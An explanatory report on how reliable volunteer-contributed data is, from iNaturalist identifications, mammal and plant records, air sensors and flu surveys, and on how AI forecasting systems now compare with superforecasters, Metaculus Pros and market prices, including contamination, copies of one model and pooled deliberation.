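The checkers were iNaturalist users, and iNaturalist assumed that their answers were right. They could see the existing identification and each other's answers. Checkers of the same record contradicted each other only 1.2% to 1.6% of the time. The organisers take this as a sign that they made few mistakes, but the figure would also be low if they had followed each other. Some users asked for a blind test, in which checkers would see only the photo. The organisers replied that they would need a blind test to measure the checkers' skill, but not to measure the records' accuracy. Their reply relies on qualified checkers not deferring to answers they can see.

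A user who commented on the March 2024 round raised a subtler problem. The organisers chose checkers who knew the species on the label. If people have mistaken a rare beetle for a common one, the record goes to checkers who know the common beetle but may never have come across the rare one. The check could therefore miss an error that a whole community of identifiers shares.

In *Expert identification blitz*, Mesaglio, Shepherd and colleagues (2025) recruited about 50 experts to review plant records from three regions of Western Australia over three weeks. They found that 97% of the Research Grade records and 89% of the unconfirmed ones were correct. In *Identification accuracy*, an iNaturalist forum post, Mesaglio describes the reviewers as professional botanists, skilled amateurs and herbarium volunteers, some of whom already used the site.

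These experts weren't fully independent either, because they added their identifications on iNaturalist itself. The study counted an expert's answer as right unless a second expert corrected it. Mesaglio also warns in *The value of expert identification blitzes* that experts left many records of difficult groups, such as acacias, unreviewed, so the overall accuracy of 92% among reviewed records is probably too high for those groups.

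Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia* reports that 83% of the wrong identifications were in the right genus. Only 0.2% of 510 sundew records were wrong, but the error rate was 28.9% in *Geleznowia*, a genus that botanists had recently split from one species into seven. Many of those records may have been right when people made them, so old records sometimes need rechecking after botanists reclassify a plant.

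### What a photo can't show

More identifiers don't help when a photo lacks the evidence needed to identify the species. Some lichens, for example, can be told apart only with a microscope or a chemical test. A lichen study quoted in the forum thread *iNat data quality in comparison to 'expert knowledge'* found that many iNaturalist lichen records were misidentified or lacked this microscopic or chemical information. By contrast, a study of reptiles and amphibians in one California county, quoted in the same thread, found no errors in its Research Grade records.

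*A Method for Conveying Confidence in iNaturalist Observations* examined 957 records of marine species that people had, or may have, introduced to new areas. It could not score 37.4% of them, either because the photos were too poor or because only a molecular test could confirm the species. Having more people review the same photos would not have made these records scorable.

White, Soltis and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying error in occurrence data*, found a similar limit for flowering plants. They took 500 Research Grade records from each of ten plant families in the south-eastern United States and tried to identify each plant with a regional guide. They judged 84% correct and 1% incorrect, and could not determine 14%, many of them sedges, whose species differ in tiny details. In the same test on scanned herbarium specimens (dried plants kept for reference), 76% were correct, 3% were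 incorrect and another 4% had outdated names. This doesn't show that volunteers are more accurate than botanists, because the people who named the specimens usually had the plant in their hands, whereas the scorers had a single image of it. The scorers could also see the existing name, so the test wasn't blind.

A moth specialist describes perhaps the cleanest check, an informal one, in the forum thread. The specialist posted photos of moths from western Canada under the names that iNaturalist's software suggested, waited six months for other users to correct them, and then confirmed the species, dissecting specimens where necessary. Users' corrections raised accuracy on the larger moths from about 80% to about 95%. Too few people tried to identify the smallest moths for the specialist to say how well users did on them. Because the specialist confirmed the species from the moths themselves,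 users who copied each other could not have affected the answers used to measure accuracy. But this was one person's test, and the specialist's post doesn't include the sample size.

### What volunteers record, and where

Even if volunteers identified every species correctly, their records would still give a distorted picture of nature. Herrera, Schalk and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier research on this in *iNaturalist and Structured Mammal Surveys Reflect Similar Species Richness*. Records cluster around roads, trails and towns, and within towns in wealthier areas with plenty of green space. People favour large, attractive animals that are easy to photograph. Many users keep a personal list and post each species only once, so their repeat sightings go unrecorded.

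Herrera, Schalk and colleagues compared iNaturalist's mammal records from 2021 and 2022 with two kinds of systematic survey, one using cameras that take a picture when an animal passes and the other using sound recorders that pick up bats' calls. They divided the country into squares 25 km across and compared the species each source had found in each square. Except for bats, they left out mammals lighter than a chipmunk because the cameras often miss them.

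| Group | Species per square, systematic surveys | Species per square, iNaturalist | Share of all recorded species that both found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer and other hoofed mammals | 1.6 | 1.6 | 63% |
| Rabbits and hares | 1.2 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Rodents | 2.5 | 3.8 | 38% |
| Carnivores | 4.4 | 3.4 | 33% |
| Bats | 5.5 | 1.5 | 14% |

The similarity in species numbers that the paper's title stresses is patchy. Herrera, Schalk and colleagues treated the two sources' species counts as comparable if they differed by no more than 15%. Their model predicts comparable numbers of rabbit and hare species across 87% of the contiguous United States, but comparable numbers of carnivore species in only 6% and of bat species nowhere. Even where the numbers matched, the species often differed. For example, both lists for a square might have three rodent species but share only one.

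Both lists are imperfect. The cameras missed many of the species that volunteers found, and the software that identifies bat calls makes mistakes. The two sources agreed best in densely populated areas, where more people can notice animals. More volunteers could therefore improve coverage, but only if they went to places that existing volunteers neglect. New users who live in the same towns and walk the same trails would mostly add more records from those places.

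White and colleagues found the same unevenness among plants when they compared about 410,000 iNaturalist records with 195,000 herbarium records from ten families. Relative to the average, the number of records per species varied almost twice as much on iNaturalist as in the herbarium collections. One plant that grows on lawns and roadsides produced a large peak in the number of records. A larger but less even set of records can be less informative, just as a huge self-selected survey can be less informative than a small random one.

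### Correcting for effort

The number of sightings is hard to interpret without knowing how often people looked. Suppose birdwatchers report a woodpecker on 40 of 400 visits to a city park and on five of ten visits to a remote forest. The park produced eight times as many reports, but the bird is probably more common in the forest, where they found it on 50% of visits rather than 10%.

iNaturalist doesn't record the visits on which people saw nothing, so an analyst has to guess at the effort. eBird, a bird-recording project run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, asks for it. Birdwatchers enter when they started, how long they watched, how far they travelled and how many people were in the group. They also say whether they listed every species they could identify. If they did, a missing species tells the analyst that they looked and didn't find it. Statistical models can then estimate how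 many birds people would report on a standard outing, for example an hour's walk at a good time of day.

This corrects for unequal effort across the places people visit. For places nobody visits, a model can only extrapolate from similar habitat, and it will be wrong if those places differ in ways the model doesn't include. Herrera, Schalk and colleagues suggest combining volunteer records with systematic surveys in one model, or keeping volunteer records for the species and areas where the two agree. That would free professional surveyors to concentrate on bats and thinly populated areas.

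### Potholes in Boston

Uneven coverage matters more when a government acts on the reports. In 2012 the city of Boston released Street Bump, an app that used a phone's motion sensor to detect bumps as its owner drove and sent their locations to the city. The researcher Kate Crawford pointed out in 2013 that poorer and older people were less likely to own smartphones. Their streets would produce fewer reports, so the city might send repair crews to wealthier areas instead.

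Suppose two districts each have 100 potholes, and drivers with the app report 60 of them in one district and 20 in the other. If the city assigns repairs in proportion to reports, the first district gets three times as many. Recruiting more drivers from the first district widens the gap. Dividing the number of bumps by the miles driven with the app on would help, for the same reason that eBird asks how long people watched. Boston avoided much of the problem by giving the app first to its own road inspectors, who drive in every part of the city.

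### Air sensors at home

Many households own a small sensor that measures fine particles in the air, such as those from smoke and traffic, and shares its readings online. PurpleAir makes the most widely studied ones in the United States. These sensors estimate the amount of particles from the light the particles scatter. Damp air makes particles swell, so the readings are often too high, and every sensor of the same design makes much the same error.

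Researchers at the US Environmental Protection Agency published a correction in 2021, using sensors that stood next to official monitors:

corrected reading = 0.524 × sensor reading − 0.0862 × relative humidity + 5.75

If a sensor shows 30 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air when the humidity is 50%, the corrected reading is 15.7 − 4.3 + 5.75, or about 17. At sites where the true average was about 9, the correction reduced the typical error of a daily average from 8 to 3 micrograms per cubic metre. This cut the squared error by about 86%.

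Because the error was largely the same from sensor to sensor, a few official monitors were enough to estimate it. The formula then applied to sensors far from any monitor. The formula needs occasional checks, because conditions can move outside the range it was built for. It gave readings that were too low in very thick wildfire smoke, so the agency later changed it.

### Reporting symptoms every week

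Sensors report automatically, but a project that tracks illness through questionnaires needs people to keep answering. Flu Near You, an American website and app, surveyed its users every Monday about any symptoms in the past week. Smolinski and colleagues reported in 2015 that, over its first two full flu seasons, the share of users with flu-like illness closely followed the CDC's official figures, which are based on reports from clinics, in both timing and size.

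The agreement on timing is the more impressive part. The official figure is the percentage of clinic visits that are for flu-like illness, while Flu Near You measured the percentage of its users who had such an illness, so there is no strong reason for the two figures to be the same size.

The number of people who sent at least one report fell by about a third, from more than 61,000 in the 2012–13 season to just under 40,000 in the next. The total number of reports still rose slightly, from about 328,000 to 337,000, because the average user sent about eight instead of five.

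If a third of its users left at random, its accuracy would hardly change. With 10,000 reports a week and 2% of people ill, the random error is only about 0.14 percentage points. The danger, as in the vaccine surveys, is that people's health affects whether they report. If all 200 sick users answer the Monday message but only 4,900 of the 9,800 healthy ones do, the estimated rate is 3.9% instead of 2%. Regular reports from healthy people are therefore as important as reports from sick ones.

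### What has to continue

Extra volunteers are most useful for catching one-off mistakes, such as a slip by a single identifier, and for filling gaps in coverage if they go somewhere new. They can't replace a microscope when a photo lacks the necessary detail, or an official monitor when every sensor reads too high. Neither has to be available all the time. In three weeks, the experts in Western Australia more than tripled the number of Research Grade records in the set they reviewed.

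Observations on iNaturalist can also be identified years later, because a photo from 2015 is still evidence of where a bird was that year. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a forum discussion of the sixth test round, users noticed that recent records were less often correct than older ones. They suggested that this may be because others have had more time to review the older records, though one user thought there was no real trend from 2017 to 2024.

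If people stop sending in new sightings, iNaturalist will gradually become less useful as a guide to where species live now, but its archive will still be useful for comparison. A flu tracker fails much sooner, because last month's reports are almost no help in estimating this week's infections, and people can't reliably fill in the missing weeks from memory. Air sensors that go offline can't measure today's smoke either, but a household can keep one running with little effort. Of these projects, only the flu tracker needs the same people to do something every week, which is the hardest thing to ask of volunteers.

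## Can AI models replace human contributors?

Unlike most volunteers, a computer program can produce a new forecast every hour at little cost. If programs forecast as well as a crowd, people may no longer need to keep sharing, or their contributions may matter only as input to the programs. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. But no system has reliably beaten the market price supplied with a question, and running many copies of one system adds little accuracy.

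### The standing in late 2026

An early comparison, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested 17 language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, only on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. Members of the public and superforecasters answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model (p < 0.001). The models did only about as well as the median member of the public, even when they had news articles and a human crowd's forecasts to work from.

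Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd on the ForecastBench leaderboard within a year as models overtook it. Superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Extrapolating the trend, the article projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

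AI models seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In April, superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

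The weak point of this comparison is the age of the human data. The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts on different questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of past human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the argument, but the institute itself says that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

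Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and AI "bots" the same questions in the same week. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method. Ten "Pro" forecasters, whom the site picks for their track records, have three days to answer each question. The bots answer in the last hour and a half. Metaculus chooses the ten best bots on a separate set of questions, pools their forecasts and compares the result with the Pros' pooled forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the score is:

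100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened, so a negative score means the Pros did better. The table's last column converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome to which the Pros gave 50%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
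| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The latest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The Pros' lead could easily be chance (p = 0.935), and a near tie over about a hundred questions is compatible with a modest lead for either side. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or from about 47.6% to 51.2% on the table's scale.

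Bots also do well in open competition with people. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and asks how far that extends to other kinds. One other kind is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasts on these questions are hard to score, whether a person or a program makes them, because only one of the two election results happens.

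### Copies of one model

Pooling judgements improves accuracy when contributors make different errors, but copies of one model make nearly the same ones. Averaging several runs removes the small random differences between them, but not the errors the model learned in training, which every copy shares. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the average of ten copies would be about as accurate as that of 1.1 independent forecasters, and a million copies would be hardly better.

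Discussion doesn't help copies of the same model either. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) put 202 Metaculus questions to groups of three models. Each model made a forecast, saw the other two forecasts with the reasoning behind them, and then revised its own. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others contained three copies of one of these. In some groups the three models also received different background facts, and in others they all received the same ones. The table gives the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability given to what happened), so lower is better.

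| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same facts | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models, different facts | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies, same facts | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies, different facts | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

When different models had the same facts, discussion cut the loss by 4%, roughly the effect of raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 61% to 62%. The evidence for this is thin because Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests without adjusting for the number, and a standard adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125. Simply combining different models may also help, since before any discussion the median of three different models had a loss 5% to 8% lower than the median of three copies of the same model.

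A larger study gives stronger evidence for the same pattern. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) took a procedure that had worked for small groups of people and repeated it with three small, cheap AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models answered alone, then exchanged messages of about seven words until they agreed on an answer, for up to ten rounds.

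In the first task, the models estimated the number of plastic discs in 14 photographs of a jar. A group's agreed answer had 16% less squared error (on a logarithmic scale) than the average of its members' first answers. Discussion also produced more accurate answers than showing each model the others' numbers. But the models were still bad at the task, as discussion only reduced the typical error from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. For a jar of 200 discs, an agreed answer of 80 or 500 would have been typical.

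In the second task, the models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half chosen for oral presentation and half rejected. Ratings the models agreed on through discussion matched the organisers' decisions better than averaged ratings did. The researchers also tested groups made up of copies of a single model on both tasks, using only 20 of the papers in the second, and found no significant gain from discussion for any of the three models.

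The researchers also had the models forecast 44 results of the 2026 football World Cup and compared the forecasts with prices on Polymarket. The models could not search the web, and their training data ended at least ten months before the tournament. Forecasts the models agreed on were more accurate than independent ones on 31 of the 44 results, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the market's (p = 0.26). That is impressive given the models' old information, but 44 results are too few to detect a small gap. The market's favourite won 35 times, so knowing which teams are usually strong helps a lot.

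A single model beat the mixed groups on each of these tasks, Google's on the jars and the football and Anthropic's on the papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that nobody could have known beforehand which model would win, so a mixed group is the safer choice. That holds for a new kind of question, but an organiser who has already scored the models' answers to a few dozen similar questions could look up which one does best.

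Different bots may also have more in common than they appear to. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the ten highest-ranked outside bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. In the same tournament, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots did slightly better than the top bot alone, but larger teams did worse, which it attributes to the lower skill of the lower-ranked bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. By contrast, no small group of top human forecasters has clearly beaten Metaculus's whole human crowd.

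### Contamination

A model tested on past events may reproduce an outcome from its training data instead of forecasting it, a problem that Douven (2026) calls contamination in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*. Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a play-money market, and separated out 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended.

Contamination had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and 44% of those that resolved later. The average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of ten larger commercial models on all 208 questions, but 8.9% worse on the 94 clean ones. Much of the larger models' apparent advantage therefore probably came from knowing what had already happened.

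Douven also tested ways of pooling the models. On the clean questions, the plain mean scored 0.313 and a formula that learned weights from earlier questions scored 0.241, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the plain mean did worse than that and the learned formula did only slightly better. Douven attributes the formula's advantage over the mean to a wisdom-of-crowds effect, because it gave more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others'. But much of the advantage may have come from keeping forecasts closer to 50%. A simpler formula that Douven derived from just two of the models scored 0.243, and it can't produce a probability above 73% or below 27%.

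Manifold's traders forecast far more accurately than the models. Even when Douven compared each model with the market price on the date its training data ended, the model's error, measured by Brier score, was 1.6 to 2.6 times as large. An earlier study, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), had found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between a crowd of 12 models and a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. Douven attributes the different results to the fact that those people each forecast at a single point in time, while Manifold's traders kept reacting to news and to each other. The models in Douven's study could not search the web, so the results show how quickly a forecaster without fresh information falls behind, but not how well the current leading systems can forecast.

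Web search can also reveal the outcome a system is meant to predict. A search about a past election, for instance, may return an article written after it. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leaks like this, which come through a system's inputs, from leaks through its training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system called AIA Forecaster that scored 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Those rounds had already resolved when the system ran, and its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. Live tournaments such as Metaculus's avoid both kinds of leak because the outcomes haven't happened yet.

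### How far AI forecasts rest on human ones

On ForecastBench's market questions, AI systems are given the current market price. A program that simply copied the price would be as accurate as the market but add nothing to it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post by a pseudonymous author, compares the benchmark's forecasters with such a copier. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions had scored worse than the price they received, and none had beaten it after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no skill beyond the price would seem to beat it by luck.

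Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the best people have not clearly beaten the market price either. The comparison matters most to an organiser who already has a market price, because adding an AI forecast to the pool may bring in little new information. The comparison can't show how AI systems perform on questions that no market covers.

The original ForecastBench design relied on human crowds in another way. Karger and colleagues scored each forecast on an unresolved market question by its distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. A system that copied the crowd would have scored very well until the crowd's forecast changed.

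Two of the results above can't come from copying current forecasts of the same question. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, and the World Cup models had no access to market prices. But both still drew on human work, since the bots can search the news and the football models had learned which teams were strong from text that people wrote. We can only guess how accurate these systems would be if developers removed every human forecast and betting price from the training data.

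Giving models more human material doesn't always help. Schneider and Schramm gave models background facts summarised from human forecasters' comments on Metaculus. The facts made no significant difference to the accuracy of the models' first forecasts, perhaps because the summaries left out what mattered.

The case for replacing contributors who observe things is much weaker. A model can learn how fast traffic usually moves on a Tuesday morning, but it can't account for a crash five minutes ago without data from a phone, a camera or a person. It also needs new data to count this week's flu cases or detect a bird in a forest that nobody has visited.

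### Are people contributing less?

There is good evidence that chatbots have reduced one kind of public sharing. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. Both beginners and experienced users became less active. These comparisons make ChatGPT the likely cause, though the estimate covers only those six months.

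When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the answer stays in a private conversation, where other programmers and future models cannot learn from it. Future models may therefore have less new human knowledge to train on. The Stack Overflow study measured the fall in posts but not any effect on later models, and it does not show that people now make fewer forecasts or record fewer wildlife sightings.

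AI help could also make a crowd's answers more alike. Suppose people's errors have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.2, and that consulting the same chatbot reduces the variance to 40 but raises the correlation to 0.6. Each person becomes much more accurate, but the expected squared error of a hundred people's average rises from 20.8 to 24.2, because more of the remaining error is shared.

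Experiments have found part of this pattern. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to each other. Stories have no right answer, so the experiment did not test accuracy.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test, in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. Those with a strong assistant were about a quarter more accurate than a control group with a weaker one. The study found no consistent evidence that the assistants made the pooled forecast worse by making people's answers more alike. Six questions are too few to settle the matter, and participants used the assistant only once.
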